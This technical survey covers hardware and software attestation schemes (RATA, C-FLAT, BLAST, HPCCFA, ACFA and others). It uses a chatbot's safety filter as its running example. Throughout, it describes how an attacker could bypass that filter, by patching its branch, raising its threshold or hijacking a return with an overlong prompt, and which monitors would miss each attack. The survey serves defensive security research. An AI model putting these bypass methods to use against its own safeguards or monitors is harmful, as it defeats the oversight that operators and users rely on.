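The proof for RATA is by contradiction. Any write after $t_0$ changes the LMT, so an attacker who writes to memory after $t_0$ can win only by producing a valid MAC for memory that contains a different LMT. An attacker who could do that could also forge reports in VRASED, the attestation system that RATA extends. VRASED's proof shows that such forgery is infeasible as long as the MAC is secure.

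That argument needs the hardware to obey certain rules. RATA-A has two, written here with $G$ for "at all times":

$$G\{\text{write to LMT} \rightarrow \text{reset}\}$$
$$G\{\text{write to program memory} \leftrightarrow \text{update LMT}\}$$

RATA-B has three rules. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon used a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, to prove that their circuits follow these rules. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer. The proof assumes that the rest of the chip works as specified and that nobody physically alters it.

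RATA also adds little hardware. On an open-source version of the MSP430, a common microcontroller, RATA-A and VRASED together add 1.4% to both the logic and the registers. RATA-B and VRASED add 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers. ERASMUS added about 14% and 13% to a version of the same chip.

Attestation is also faster. Once the verifier has checked the full program, the device can send a MAC over just the 32-byte LMT field until something changes. This takes constant time instead of growing with the size of the program. For 8 KB of code at 8 MHz, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report about 50 milliseconds, compared with a second for VRASED. A verifier that requests attestation once a month can still detect a one-second attack, and more frequent requests only let it do so sooner.

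The same record helps with malware that moves between devices. Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, point out that if a verifier checks device A before device B, malware can move from B to A between the checks, and the verifier will conclude that both are clean. With RATA, the verifier can compare the periods in which each device was unchanged. If A hasn't changed since 8:00 and B since 8:40, and the verifier sent both requests at 10:00, then both were clean from 8:40 to 10:00.

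### What RATA misses

RATA records changes only to program memory. The chips it targets can't execute code from data memory, so this is enough to catch injected code. RATA can't detect an attacker who changes data or hijacks a return address, since neither requires a write to program memory.

If the safety filter ran on such a chip, RATA would expose the patch to line 2, however briefly it lasted. It would expose a change to the threshold only if the threshold were stored with the code. It would not detect a hijacked return from `score_prompt` or an operator sending prompts to another machine. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues treat proofs of execution, control-flow attestation and data-flow attestation (which also checks the program's data) as further layers for these problems. Most of those layers need to check the underlying code each time, so RATA reduces the computation they require.

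RATA also requires a new chip design, so nobody can add it to devices already in use. And it only detects tampering. *CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022) describes similar hardware that prevents it. CASU resets the chip if anything other than an authenticated update tries to write to the program, or if code outside the approved region tries to run. The verifier then doesn't need to measure the code again between updates.

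### PDRIMA: measuring the trusted side of a phone-class chip

Arm TrustZone, which is common in phones and embedded devices, divides a processor into a normal world for ordinary software and a secure world for sensitive code. Several systems use the secure world to check the normal one. *PDRIMA*, a December 2025 paper from the designers of PS-UIE, describes how to check the secure world itself. Its prototype runs on OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world.

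PDRIMA takes measurements at three points. When the secure world starts up or loads an application, it hashes the kernel, the built-in services and the application's code. While the system runs, it records selected events, such as requests from the normal world to a secure application, along with their parameters and results. If more than a set interval has passed since the last measurement, it hashes the unchanging parts of the code again and compares the new hashes with the originals. If the hashes differ, it can block the call in progress or raise an alert.

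A policy in the signed kernel image determines which events PDRIMA measures, and PDRIMA ignores any event that no rule covers. It records all measurements in a log, backed by four software registers that work like a TPM's. A remote verifier can request a signed copy.

This should catch a patch that is still in place when PDRIMA measures again, but it is much less useful against one that erases itself. The paper's threat model excludes TOCTOU attacks. Policy fixes the interval between measurements, so an attacker who knows it can tamper just after one measurement and restore the code before the next. PDRIMA also shares IMA's weakness, since an attacker who takes over the secure world's kernel could turn off the measurements.

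The evaluation used a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer. PDRIMA increased startup time from 285 to 376 milliseconds (32%). Loading a 51 KB application went from 63 to 80 milliseconds with measurement alone, and to 88 when PDRIMA also compared the result with an approved value. The paper gives no timings for repeated measurement, but hashing the 305 KB kernel at startup took 20 milliseconds, so doing that every 10 seconds would probably take about 0.2% of one core's time. With so little overhead, it's a pity that the design doesn't make measurement times unpredictable.

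### What a server would need

RATA can be so simple because a microcontroller's program stays at fixed addresses and rarely changes, which makes any unexpected write suspicious. A server's operating system loads programs into whatever memory is free and may later use the same memory for data. A record of the last write to memory as a whole would change constantly, so it wouldn't reveal tampering. The hardware would have to track which pages (small, fixed-size pieces of memory) hold code at any given time.

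It would also have to deal with the page tables, which the kernel uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations. An attacker in the kernel could leave the original filter untouched and redirect its address to a patched copy elsewhere, and a log of writes to the original page would not record the change.

AMD's SEV-SNP already has some of the necessary parts. Mao and Chang explain that the hardware keeps separate read, write and execute permissions on each page for each of a guest's four privilege levels. A monitor at the top level can change the permissions of the levels below with an instruction called RMPADJUST. After checking a program, the monitor could stop Linux from writing to the program's code, and refuse execute permission for every page it hasn't approved. An attacker in the kernel then couldn't patch line 2 or run a patched copy. VMPL-KMI already locks the code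 of kernel modules in this way.

Locking pages like this would be closer to CASU than to RATA, because it prevents changes. To also give a verifier a history, the monitor would have to log each page unlock, and the signed report would have to cover that log. On Intel TDX, the runtime registers could hold such a record, but something outside the guest's kernel would still have to detect the writes.

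Even this would protect only compiled code. If the filter is a Python module, line 2 is data in the interpreter's memory, alongside variables that change all the time, so the monitor couldn't lock it without breaking the program. But the monitor could make the pages holding the classifier's weights read-only, since the weights don't change while the filter runs. That wouldn't protect a copy of the weights in a GPU's own memory, which a verifier could check only by having the machine hash it again.

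## C-FLAT: hashing the path a program takes

Even repeated memory measurements fail to detect a hijacked return address. *C-FLAT*, which Abera and colleagues published in 2016, was the first control-flow attestation scheme. It extends a hash every time the program jumps, much as a TDX guest extends a register every time it loads something, so the final value depends on the whole path the program took.

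The verifier prepares in advance. It works out the program's control-flow graph, calculates the hash of every path that the graph permits, and stores the results in a database. The device is too small to hold the graph, so it only records. To request evidence, the verifier sends a challenge $c$, which names the code to run and includes a nonce. The device runs the code while a protected component, the measurement engine, hashes the path. The engine then signs the result, called $Auth$, together with the challenge:

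$$r = \text{Sig}_K(Auth,\ c)$$

Only the engine can read the key $K$. If $Auth$ is in the database, the program took a permitted path. The device also attests its code in the ordinary way, so the verifier knows which program the path belongs to.

The measurement engine runs in the secure world of Arm TrustZone, where the program can't alter it. To notify the engine of each jump, Abera and colleagues wrote a tool that replaces every branch, call and return in the compiled program with a jump to a short piece of tracing code. This code works out where the original instruction was going, passes the source and destination to the engine, and then jumps to the destination.

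The tracing code runs in the normal world, alongside the program, so an attacker who could overwrite it could send the engine a false path. C-FLAT relies on static attestation to reveal changes to the tracing code, and on memory permissions that prevent writes to executable code while the program runs.

### Three paths through the filter

C-FLAT divides a program into nodes, which are stretches of code with a jump only at the end. Each time the program leaves a node, the engine computes

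$$H_i = H(H_{prev},\ N_i)$$

where $N_i$ identifies the node and $H_{prev}$ is the previous hash, or zero at the start.

Suppose the safety filter has five nodes, with `score_prompt` and `model_answer` simplified to one node each. Node A calls `score_prompt`, S is the body of that function, C compares the score with the threshold, R returns the refusal, and M returns the model's answer. Every request begins with the same two steps:

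$$H_1 = H(0,\ A)$$
$$H_2 = H(H_1,\ S)$$

After that, the hash depends on where the program goes next.

| What happens | Nodes | Final hash |
|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses | A, S, C, R | $H(H(H_2, C), R)$ |
| The filter lets the model answer | A, S, C, M | $H(H(H_2, C), M)$ |
| An overlong prompt hijacks the return from `score_prompt` | A, S, M | $H(H_2, M)$ |

The verifier's database contains the hashes of the refusing and answering paths, but not of the hijacked path. The attacker can't change the hash to one in the database by running more code, for the same reason that an operator can't restore a TDX register's expected value by extending it again.

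### Loops and returns

Loops need special treatment because otherwise every extra iteration would change the final hash. Suppose `score_prompt` processes a prompt word by word and handles known and unknown words differently. It can then take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, legitimate paths for a ten-word prompt and about $10^{90}$ for a 300-word prompt, which is more than any database could hold.

C-FLAT treats each loop as a small program of its own. When execution enters the loop, the engine sets the current hash aside and starts a new chain from zero. Each iteration produces a hash, and the engine counts how many times each hash occurs. When the loop ends, the engine resumes from the hash it set aside. For the ten-word prompt, $Auth$ contains the main hash, one hash for known words with a count of, say, seven, and one for unknown words with a count of three. The verifier needs only the two loop hashes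 in its database, and can then decide whether the counts are reasonable. However, $Auth$ does not record the order in which the known and unknown words appeared.

Functions with several callers cause a different problem. Suppose the server also calls `score_prompt` from a nightly self-test. The control-flow graph then allows `score_prompt` to return to either the filter or the self-test. When the filter calls `score_prompt`, an attacker could make it return to the self-test instead, and every jump on that path would be in the graph. C-FLAT prevents this by numbering each call and its matching return during the analysis. The verifier accepts a hash only if the function returned to the place that called it. This works well for direct calls, but when a program calls a function through a pointer, the analysis may not find every possible target, and the verifier may have to accept more returns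 than it should.

### The syringe pump

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on the control program of an open-source syringe pump, which dispenses small, exact amounts of fluid. They moved the program from its original Arduino microcontroller to a Raspberry Pi 2, which has TrustZone, and ran it without an operating system. The program had 13,000 instructions, and its control-flow graph had 332 edges (permitted jumps), 20 of them loops. They attested only the part that runs just after someone enters a command. The longest $Auth$ was 1,527 bytes.

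Attestation added 1.2 seconds to dispensing 0.5 ml, 2.4 seconds to 1 ml and 4.8 seconds to 2 ml. Abera and colleagues compare this with typical medical flow rates, at which each of those doses takes an hour, and calculate an overhead of 0.03% to 0.13%. That is a fair measure of what a patient would notice, but it greatly understates how much attestation slows the program. Yadav (2026), in *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation*, timed the same program without attestation on a newer Raspberry Pi, and it took 1.28 seconds for 0.5 ml and 5.12 seconds for 2 ml. By this comparison, C-FLAT nearly doubles the program's running time. This hardly matters for a syringe pump, which spends most of its time waiting, but it would be a bigger problem for a busy server.

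The engine's work in the secure world took between 72% and 80% of the added time, and switching in and out of the secure world took most of the rest. The total added time grew in proportion to the number of jumps.

A second test used a soldering iron's temperature controller, which has 70,000 instructions. Attesting one pass through its control loop took 237 microseconds, or about 0.02% of each second if the verifier checks one pass per second.

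To test detection, Abera and colleagues wrote three exploits for the pump:

- A return-oriented attack made the pump dispense fluid that nobody had requested. It produced a hash that wasn't in the database.
- An attack on the variable that stores the dose made the pump dispense the wrong amount. The program's path stayed within the graph, but the main loop ran a different number of times.
- An attack on the table that translates keypad signals made the program behave as if someone had pressed a key. The number of iterations in the key-reading loop revealed which key the program thought it was.

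C-FLAT's evidence was enough to expose all three attacks, but the verifier needs more information than the database contains to detect the ones on data.

### Attacks that follow a valid path

The verifier can detect a wrong dose only if it has the correct dose for comparison. In Yadav's repeat of the experiment, the loop ran 68 times for 10 microlitres and 75 times for 11, so a count of 75 is evidence of an attack if the doctor ordered 10 microlitres but not if the order was for 11. Detecting the keypad attack requires even more information, about what happened at the bedside. Abera and colleagues say that the verifier can recognize this attack "assuming the verifier knows that the physical key has not been pressed".

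So C-FLAT can catch data attacks when the verifier already knows how the device should behave. The verifier rarely knows this for a safety filter. If an attack raises the filter's threshold, a dangerous prompt can produce the same $Auth$ as a harmless one. To detect this, the verifier would have to know which prompts should have been refused, which is what the filter is there to decide.

Changing the classifier's weights is just as hard to detect. A neural network typically performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever its weights are, so the path through `score_prompt` doesn't change.

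The verifier could run its own copy of the filter on the same prompt, which Yadav describes as the fallback for C-FLAT when the database has no entry for an input. But a verifier that does this for every prompt might as well do the filtering itself, and it would have to see every prompt, which users may not want. Checking a random 1% of prompts would take less computation, and if an attacker sent 50 dangerous ones, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one would be checked. Even these spot checks would need a signature that covers the input. C-FLAT's signature covers the path and the challenge but not the input, so an operator could hand over a harmless prompt and claim that the path belonged to it.

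A verifier that sees the hashes for thousands of requests might notice that refusals had stopped altogether. It wouldn't notice one refusal going missing.

Some attacks don't affect any branch. Abera and colleagues describe a program that reads from a buffer and sends the contents over the network. If an attacker changes the buffer's pointer to point to a private key, the program sends out the key while following its normal path. In a chatbot, the same attack could send one customer another customer's conversation. C-FLAT excludes these pure data attacks from its scope. *Control-Flow Attestation*, a survey of 31 schemes by Sha, Shepherd and colleagues (2024), describes another, in which an attacker changes the arguments that a program passes to `execve`, the Linux call that starts other programs. The attacker can then run arbitrary commands without the program leaving its control-flow graph.

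Recording some of the data helps. OAT, a later scheme for embedded devices, also checks the values of variables that the developer marks as critical. If the filter's evidence included the threshold at every comparison, a value of 1.1 would stand out. This is practical for one number but not for a classifier's millions or billions of weights, which the machine would have to hash in memory.

### From one hash to a full log

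C-FLAT's loop counters reduce the number of valid hashes from loops, but not from ordinary branches. A function with 30 independent `if` statements in a row has $2^{30}$ paths, more than a billion, even without loops. Researchers call this path explosion. Abera and colleagues avoided it partly by choosing a small program and partly by filling the database from test runs instead of fully analyzing the graph. With that shortcut, a legitimate path that no test triggered would look like an attack.

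A single hash is also of little use after an attack. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) points out that the verifier can tell from the hash that a run was invalid, but not which path the program took, so it can't work out which vulnerability the attacker exploited or how to fix it.

Most later schemes therefore send the full log of every jump's destination. The verifier checks each jump against the graph, so it doesn't need a database of whole paths. For the hijacked filter, it would find the jump from `score_prompt` to line 4, which would identify the function to examine for a bug.

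A log of jump destinations can outgrow the device's memory. If each destination takes up four bytes, a microcontroller with 256 KB of free memory runs out of space after 65,536 jumps. LiteHAX, a design with custom hardware, saves space by using one bit for each conditional branch, since the program either takes the branch or doesn't. Many schemes replace repeated loop iterations with a count. Others send the log in pieces whenever the memory fills up, which saves space but requires more communication.

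Tyler and colleagues get much larger savings by using information the verifier already has about the program. Their system, RESPEC-CFA, shortens each entry in two steps. Programs on microcontrollers occupy a small, fixed region of memory, so if a program jumps to address `0x08246188`, its previous jump probably also went to an address starting with `0x0824`. If so, the system drops those first two bytes and keeps only `6188`. It then replaces what remains with a Huffman code, which is shorter for more common values. In one of their illustrations, the two steps shrink this entry from 32 bits to 2.

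Computing a good Huffman code takes more processing than a small chip can spare, so the verifier does it using logs from earlier runs and sends the table to the device along with the challenge. The device keeps the table in the secure world so that an attacker can't change it to make the code for a malicious jump decode to a harmless one.

Tyler and colleagues tested this on six microcontroller programs, including a syringe pump and a GPS receiver. Dropping the shared bytes cut the logs by just under 50%, the most that dropping two bytes out of four could achieve. Both steps together cut them by 68.7% to 90.1%. An earlier system, SpecCFA, uses a single short symbol for each sequence of jumps that the verifier expects to see often. Combining it with RESPEC-CFA reduced the logs by 91.5% to 99.7%, so a 1 MB log would shrink to between 3 KB and 85 KB. The compression loses no information, so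 the log would still record an attack that sends the program down an unusual path, but that path would compress badly.

### Attesting a whole program

Sending less data doesn't reduce the time it takes to record the path. C-FLAT switches into the secure world at every jump, which is tolerable only because it attests a small part of a small program. Yadav counted the switches needed to attest whole programs. Across 15 benchmarks for embedded devices, the counts ranged from 2 million to 1.6 billion. One switch took about 190 microseconds on Yadav's Raspberry Pi, so the benchmark with the most switches, which normally finishes in 15 seconds, would spend three and a half days switching.

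Sampling didn't solve this. When Yadav attested a random 1% of function calls, one benchmark's running time still rose from 12 seconds to 23 minutes. Sampling also leaves most of the program unobserved.

BLAST, which Yadav developed with Vinod Ganapathy, avoids most of the switches by keeping the log in the program's own memory. The log has two halves. When one is full, the secure world hashes it while the program writes to the other. Because the program could overwrite the log, BLAST adds a check after every instruction that stores data and stops the program if the instruction wrote to the log.

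BLAST also writes fewer entries, using a numbering method that Ball and Larus invented for measuring software performance. For example, a function with three `if` statements in a row has eight possible paths. BLAST could add 4 to a counter if the program takes the first branch, 2 if it takes the second, and 1 if it takes the third. The total, from 0 to 7, identifies the path, so the whole function needs only one log entry. A total of 5 means the program took the first and third branches. Loops and calls to other functions still need their own entries.

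With these changes, attesting the whole program made the benchmarks 67% slower on average (ranging from 9% to 141%) when a spare processor core did the hashing, and 175% slower on average without one. For the syringe pump, BLAST added about 0.15 seconds at every dose, even though, unlike C-FLAT, it covered the entire program.

The largest raw log was 1.4 GB, for a program that normally runs for half a minute. BLAST usually sends only a hash, but if the verifier requests the full path, the device can compress the log by replacing repeated sequences with names. The log `abcdbc` becomes `aXdX`, where `X` stands for `bc`, and `X` can itself become part of a longer sequence. The compressed log was under a kilobyte for 11 of the 15 benchmarks and 258 KB at worst. Benchmarks repeat the same work many times, though, so their logs probably compress better than those of a server that handles a different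 prompt each time.

### Tracing branches in hardware

Many processors can already record their own branches, because engineers need this for debugging. Intel Processor Trace writes a compressed record to memory as the program runs, with one bit for each conditional branch and an address for each indirect jump, whose destination the program calculates at run time. Arm's equivalent, a family of components called CoreSight, produces a similar stream on larger chips. Some microcontrollers have a simpler CoreSight component, the Micro Trace Buffer, which stores the source and destination of recent jumps. None of these methods requires rewriting the program or stopping it at each jump.

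Ammar and colleagues list several systems that use these features, mostly to run checks on the machine itself. SHERLOC, for example, combines the Micro Trace Buffer with TrustZone to check a microcontroller's jumps after they happen. At least one research group has used Intel Processor Trace to produce evidence for a remote verifier.

This is harder on servers, where a core can execute around a billion branches a second. Even at one bit per branch, that produces 125 MB of trace every second, which somebody has to store, sign and check. Manufacturers may also switch off the debugging hardware before they ship a device, since it could help an attacker. Cirne, Sousa and colleagues (2025) explain in *RunPBA* that Arm's security framework for connected devices calls for disabling potentially intrusive debugging features, such as debug ports, once a device is in its secure state. A CPU trace also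 doesn't cover GPU kernels, the programs that run on a graphics processor, and a filter's classifier would often run there. WarpGuard adds tracing for GPU kernels.

A more basic problem is that the kernel on an ordinary server controls the tracing hardware and the memory that holds the trace, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can turn tracing off or edit the results before anything signs them. Software tracing has the same weakness, because the kernel could change the log or the saved registers whenever it interrupts a program that BLAST is attesting. Yadav's second system, SULFUR, addresses this with a modified operating system and a small trusted monitor. It uses a feature of Arm processors that can block the kernel from accessing a program's memory, and the monitor checks changes to sensitive settings before they take effect. This added 1.94% overhead compared with attesting the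 same program on ordinary Linux, but the server has to run SULFUR's operating system.

### Does built-in CFI make this unnecessary?

While researchers were reducing the overhead of path attestation, processor makers built control-flow integrity into their chips. Intel's version, Control-flow Enforcement Technology, includes a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses. When `score_prompt` finishes, the processor compares the return address on the ordinary stack with the protected copy and stops the program if they differ, so the attacker who sent the overlong prompt gets no answer. With C-FLAT, the verifier detects the hijack only after the run. By then the answer may already have reached the attacker, unless the system holds its output until a check passes, as HPCCFA does.

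CFI is plainly better for stopping this attack, and Ammar and colleagues agree that it is the best choice for detecting attacks on the machine itself. A verifier could also get some assurance from load-time hashes, by checking that the machine booted a kernel that turns CFI on and loaded a program built to use it. If CFI worked perfectly, the correct code would then always run the comparison before answering. The case for path attestation depends largely on how far CFI is from working perfectly.

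Defences against control-flow hijacking can be bypassed. Ammar and colleagues describe an attack called CHOP, which gets around even hardware shadow stacks by exploiting the way programs clean up the stack after an error. PACMAN defeated Arm's pointer authentication, which adds a cryptographic check to addresses, on Apple's M1 chip. Cirne and colleagues discuss a weakness in another Arm feature, Branch Target Identification, which allows indirect jumps to land only on specially marked instructions. Compilers mark the start of every function, so an attacker who controls a function pointer can still jump to the start of any function, which in the filter would include `model_answer`. Cirne and colleagues add that such attacks are difficult to build in practice.

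A full log would contain the unexpected jump in each of these cases, as long as the scheme records every indirect jump and return. The log can also reveal ordinary programming mistakes. If a developer left a test page on the server that calls `model_answer` directly, CFI would permit the call because it is part of the program. A verifier with the log could check that every call to `model_answer` comes straight after a comparison in the filter, and would find the mistake the first time someone used the page. This check requires no knowledge of the prompt, so it is a much better use of path evidence than trying to judge whether a particular answer was right.

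However, Ammar and colleagues found that nobody had yet demonstrated a verifier that uses path evidence to uncover complex attacks and their causes. Most existing verifiers check the log against the graph or simulate a shadow stack, and CFI can do both on the machine itself. RAGE, one of the few exceptions, trains a neural network on earlier logs to recognize unusual paths. Until there are better verifiers, much of the advantage over CFI is theoretical.

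A compromised device could also refuse to send its log, in which case the verifier knows only that no valid report arrived. Some newer designs, such as ACFA and TRACES, add a mechanism that makes sure the evidence reaches the verifier. Ammar and colleagues call this runtime auditing.

The two methods can work together. Cirne and colleagues' RunPBA uses the CFI features of recent Arm microcontrollers to detect hijacking attempts and reports them in the device's attestation. It slowed two sets of benchmarks by about 1% and 4.7%, far less than BLAST, though on different programs and hardware. But the attestation shows only that the processor caught a forbidden jump, so RunPBA would miss both the forgotten test page and any attack that the CFI features allow. An operator who mainly wants to keep outsiders from hijacking the filter should turn on CFI first. Full path logs are worth the overhead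 only if the verifier has specific rules to check, like the one about `model_answer`.

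## HPCCFA: checking the path inside an enclave before output is released

HPCCFA, which Pott and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps a filter's answer inside the TEE until a check of the program's path succeeds. This means it can stop a hijacked filter's answer from reaching the attacker, which C-FLAT can't do. The check happens on the same machine, so it doesn't have to wait for a network.

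The prototype uses Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors. Keystone protects single programs, called enclaves, instead of whole virtual machines. An enclave can't use the network or the disk by itself, so it puts a request in memory that it shares with an ordinary program, the host application, and then gives up control. A small piece of trusted software, the security monitor, carries out each of these switches and controls which memory the enclaves and the operating system can access.

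HPCCFA uses two enclaves. The tracee runs the program, and the tracer checks it. Suppose the tracee is a chatbot server that includes the safety filter:

1. The host application puts a prompt in the shared memory. The monitor then blocks the host's access to that memory and starts the tracee.
2. The tracee runs the filter, writes an answer to the shared memory and exits.
3. The tracer asks the monitor for its record of the run and checks whether the program could legitimately have run that way.
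4. If so, the monitor unblocks the memory and the host application sends the answer. If not, the monitor stops the tracee and leaves the memory blocked.

HPCCFA checks only when the tracee exits, which may be after millions of jumps, because checking every jump as it happens would be far too slow. Before then, a hijacked tracee can skip the comparison and write a forbidden answer, but nobody outside the enclave can read it. Pott and colleagues argue that this is acceptable as long as the tracer detects the hijack before anything outside the enclave changes.

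That argument does not cover covert channels, which the HPCCFA paper leaves out of scope. A hijacked enclave could leak data through one by, for example, using the processor's caches in a pattern that the host can detect by timing its own memory accesses. The paper suggests that periodic checks would limit how much an attacker could leak this way.

The host also mustn't be able to run the tracee alone or with a fake tracer that approves everything. So the tracee's metadata contains the hash of its tracer, and the tracee's attestation report covers that metadata. The monitor compares this hash with the hash of any enclave that tries to attach, and it won't run the tracee until the matching enclave has attached. The tracer is tied to the tracee less directly, through the control-flow graph it uses, which is specific to one program. A new version of the program needs a new tracer, whose hash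 then goes into the new version's metadata.

A client therefore needs only an ordinary load-time report. If the report identifies a tracer the client trusts, every output from the enclave has passed that tracer's check, and the client never has to read a log.

### Counting events instead of recording jumps

The monitor records readings from hardware performance counters rather than a list of jumps. Most processors have these counters so that engineers can find slow code. They count events such as completed instructions, branches and memory reads. The monitor starts the counters just before the tracee runs, stops them when it exits, and notes the exit address. The tracee can't alter the readings, even if an attacker controls it completely.

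*GuaranTEE* (Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris, 2022), an earlier design with two enclaves, lacks this protection. It puts the tracing code inside the program it traces, much as C-FLAT does, so an attacker who takes over the enclave can tamper with that code.

HPCCFA uses only counters that give the same result whenever the same code runs, such as the number of instructions, so it can't use the number of cache misses. Pott and colleagues ran every instruction their chip supports in a test enclave to find out how much each one adds to each counter. They can then predict the counts for any block of code by adding up the amounts for its instructions.

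The tracer knows where a segment (the stretch between two exits) began and ended, and it knows the counts. It has to decide whether any permitted path between those two points produces them. It takes each path without loops, whose counts are $p$, and looks for a way to add loops so that the total equals the measurement $m$:

$$m = p + x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + \dots + x_n v_n$$

Each $v_i$ is the set of counts for one round of a loop, and each $x_i$ is the number of rounds, which must be a non-negative integer. The tracer accepts the segment if a solution exists for at least one path.

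### A hijack that matches

Suppose the tracer uses two counters, one for instructions and one for branches. Excluding loops, the filter's path from prompt to answer takes 200 instructions and 20 branches. The comparison with the threshold accounts for 8 of those instructions and 1 branch. `score_prompt` loops once per word, and each word takes 12 instructions and 2 branches.

An honest run on a 1,000-word prompt gives 12,200 instructions and 2,020 branches. If the prompt hijacks the return address and skips the comparison, the counts are 12,192 and 2,019. The tracer tries to explain them with some number of words $x$:

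$$200 + 12x = 12{,}192 \qquad 20 + 2x = 2{,}019$$

The first equation gives 999.33 words and the second gives 999.5, so the tracer rejects the run.

Now suppose the loop handles unknown words differently, using 20 instructions and 3 branches for each. The attacker's prompt has 700 known words and 300 unknown ones.

| Run | Instructions | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, 700 known and 300 unknown words | 192 + 8,400 + 6,000 = 14,592 | 19 + 1,400 + 900 = 2,319 |
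| Honest, 701 known and 299 unknown words | 200 + 8,412 + 5,980 = 14,592 | 20 + 1,402 + 897 = 2,319 |

An unknown word takes 8 more instructions and 1 more branch than a known word, and the attacker saved exactly that many by skipping the comparison. The tracer has no information about the prompt, so it accepts the hijacked run as a legitimate one with a slightly different mix of words.

A third counter could expose the attack. Suppose the path without loops reads memory 30 times, including twice for the comparison, while a known word takes 5 reads and an unknown word takes 9. The hijacked run then makes 6,228 reads and the honest one 6,226, and no other mix of words fits all three counts. But real programs have many more loops, and with enough different loops, some combination matches almost any measurement, so the check becomes useless.

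### How much it catches

Pott and colleagues tested HPCCFA with two enclaves on a VisionFive 2, a small RISC-V computer. One enclave printed "Hello, World!", and the other used a small cryptographic library to sign a message and verify the signature. The team recorded valid runs and then altered them slightly, such as by removing, replacing or inserting one block of code. A real attack would probably change more and be easier to catch.

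The segments ranged from under 100 instructions to over 100 million, so the researchers calculated each detection rate twice, once counting all segments equally and once weighting them by instruction count. The table gives the results for removing one block.

| Setup | Hello, by segment | Hello, by instruction | Signing, by segment | Signing, by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 counters | 92.3% | 97.3% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
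| 17 counters | 99.1% | 99.7% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| 17 counters and more exits | 99.1% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

The signing program does nearly all its work in a few long segments full of loops, where the tracer caught almost nothing. Going from 3 counters to 17 hardly helped, partly because many of the new ones count instructions that these programs almost never use.

Shorter segments improved detection. The researchers added 49 exits to the signing program, some inside nested loops, which increased the number of segments in a run from 30 to 102,619. The tracer then caught every change they tried. An attacker who controls the program can skip the extra exits, but skipping them creates a segment with no permitted path between its two ends.

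A large caveat to the perfect score is that the chip can count only three things at once, so Pott and colleagues calculated what the other 14 counters would have shown. They suggest, but didn't test, choosing the counters at random for each segment, so that an attacker would have to match all of them to be safe.

The extra exits also make the program much slower. The signing program normally takes 0.81 seconds. It took 1.88 seconds with 30 segments and 11.7 seconds with 102,619, which is 14.4 times as long as normal. A separate server then solved the equations, which took a further 1 minute 29 seconds for the 30 segments and 23 minutes 13 seconds for the 102,619.

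Only 788 of those segments were distinct, so a tracer that cached its earlier results could finish in 1 minute 9 seconds. Even then, running and checking the program would take about 100 times as long as just running it. The prototype's tracer only saves the counts to a file, so the tests never held back an output while a real check ran.

Some of this is fixable, because the extra exits have nothing to send. The monitor could save the counts and let the tracee continue immediately, without involving the host. Pott and colleagues think an optimized version could halve the measurement overhead. A chatbot, though, usually shows its answer piece by piece, and each piece would also have to wait for a check. Unless the operator added extra exits along the way, holding the whole answer for a single check would make the segment longer, and detection is worst on long segments.

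### Never rejecting a valid run

When HPCCFA rejects a run, it stops the program, so a false alarm would shut down a healthy server. Pott and colleagues therefore designed the tracer to accept every valid path, which means it also accepts some invalid ones. It allows any number of loop iterations, even if the source code fixes the number at 16, so it would miss the attack on the syringe pump's dose, which C-FLAT's loop counts could expose. It also accepts iterations of an inner loop without any of the outer loop, which can't happen in a real run.

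The guarantee depends on a complete control-flow graph. The analysis tool missed some destinations of indirect jumps, and finding them required modifying a compiler. The tracer also can't handle recursion, where a function calls itself. Keystone's own support code uses recursion, so the tracer skips those segments, leaving them unchecked.

Other systems accept some false alarms. *LightFAt* (Gonzalez-Gomez, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) also uses performance counters, but it trains a classifier to recognize normal runs, so it doesn't need a graph. Its monitoring added only 1.26% to the running time of a test program. The classifier missed 1.18% of attacks and flagged 5.61% of normal runs. That false-alarm rate could be fine for alerting an administrator, but if a chatbot that handles a million requests a day blocked every flagged run, it would refuse about 56,000 legitimate requests.

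GuaranTEE builds its graph from test runs, as C-FLAT's prototype did, so it can raise false alarms too. It only logs its findings for the service's owner and doesn't block anything. In Morbitzer and colleagues' example, the service signs health certificates. Its owner can revoke a bad certificate later, but a chatbot's operator can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

In the safety filter, HPCCFA could catch the hijacked return and probably some patches. For example, if an attacker replaces the branch on line 2 with an instruction that does nothing, the instruction count stays the same but the branch count drops by one. Like C-FLAT, HPCCFA would miss a raised threshold. Clients also can't use it to determine which answer a check belonged to, which they could do with per-response attestation such as Proof-of-Guardrail.

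The design is also far from working on an AI server. Pott and colleagues expect it could move to Intel TDX or Arm CCA, which both have a trusted layer that could do the monitor's job. However, only Intel can change the TDX module. A confidential virtual machine also runs far more code than a small signing program, and the processor's counters don't cover GPU activity.

### Auditing: making sure the log arrives

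HPCCFA rejects a run when no permitted path fits the counts. The counts don't identify which jump was wrong, so they are little help in finding the bug. A full log would help, provided that it reaches the verifier. On microcontrollers, control-flow auditing ensures this by pausing the program until the verifier confirms receipt.

*ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) describes the first such design. Extra hardware on the chip logs every jump. The hardware interrupts the program and starts a small piece of trusted code when the log is full, a timer runs out, the program finishes or the device restarts. This code sends the log to the verifier and keeps resending it until an authenticated reply arrives. In the reply, the verifier either lets the program continue or orders a repair, such as shutting the device down, wiping its memory or installing new software. Malware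 can't disable the interrupt, and if it forces a restart, the trusted code runs again.

ACFA adds about 19% to the hardware of a simple MSP430 processor core. In a demonstration, the verifier found a hijacked return in the second report and shut the device down. Each exchange took 0.66 to 0.77 seconds. The demonstration program, which checks a password and takes six sensor readings, needed four exchanges in a normal run, so it was paused for about three seconds in total.

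*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) needs no new hardware. It puts the trusted code in the secure world of an ordinary Arm microcontroller and inserts tracing calls into the program. Auditing added 12.5 to 268 milliseconds to programs that normally take 1.2 milliseconds or less, and most of that time was spent sending the log.

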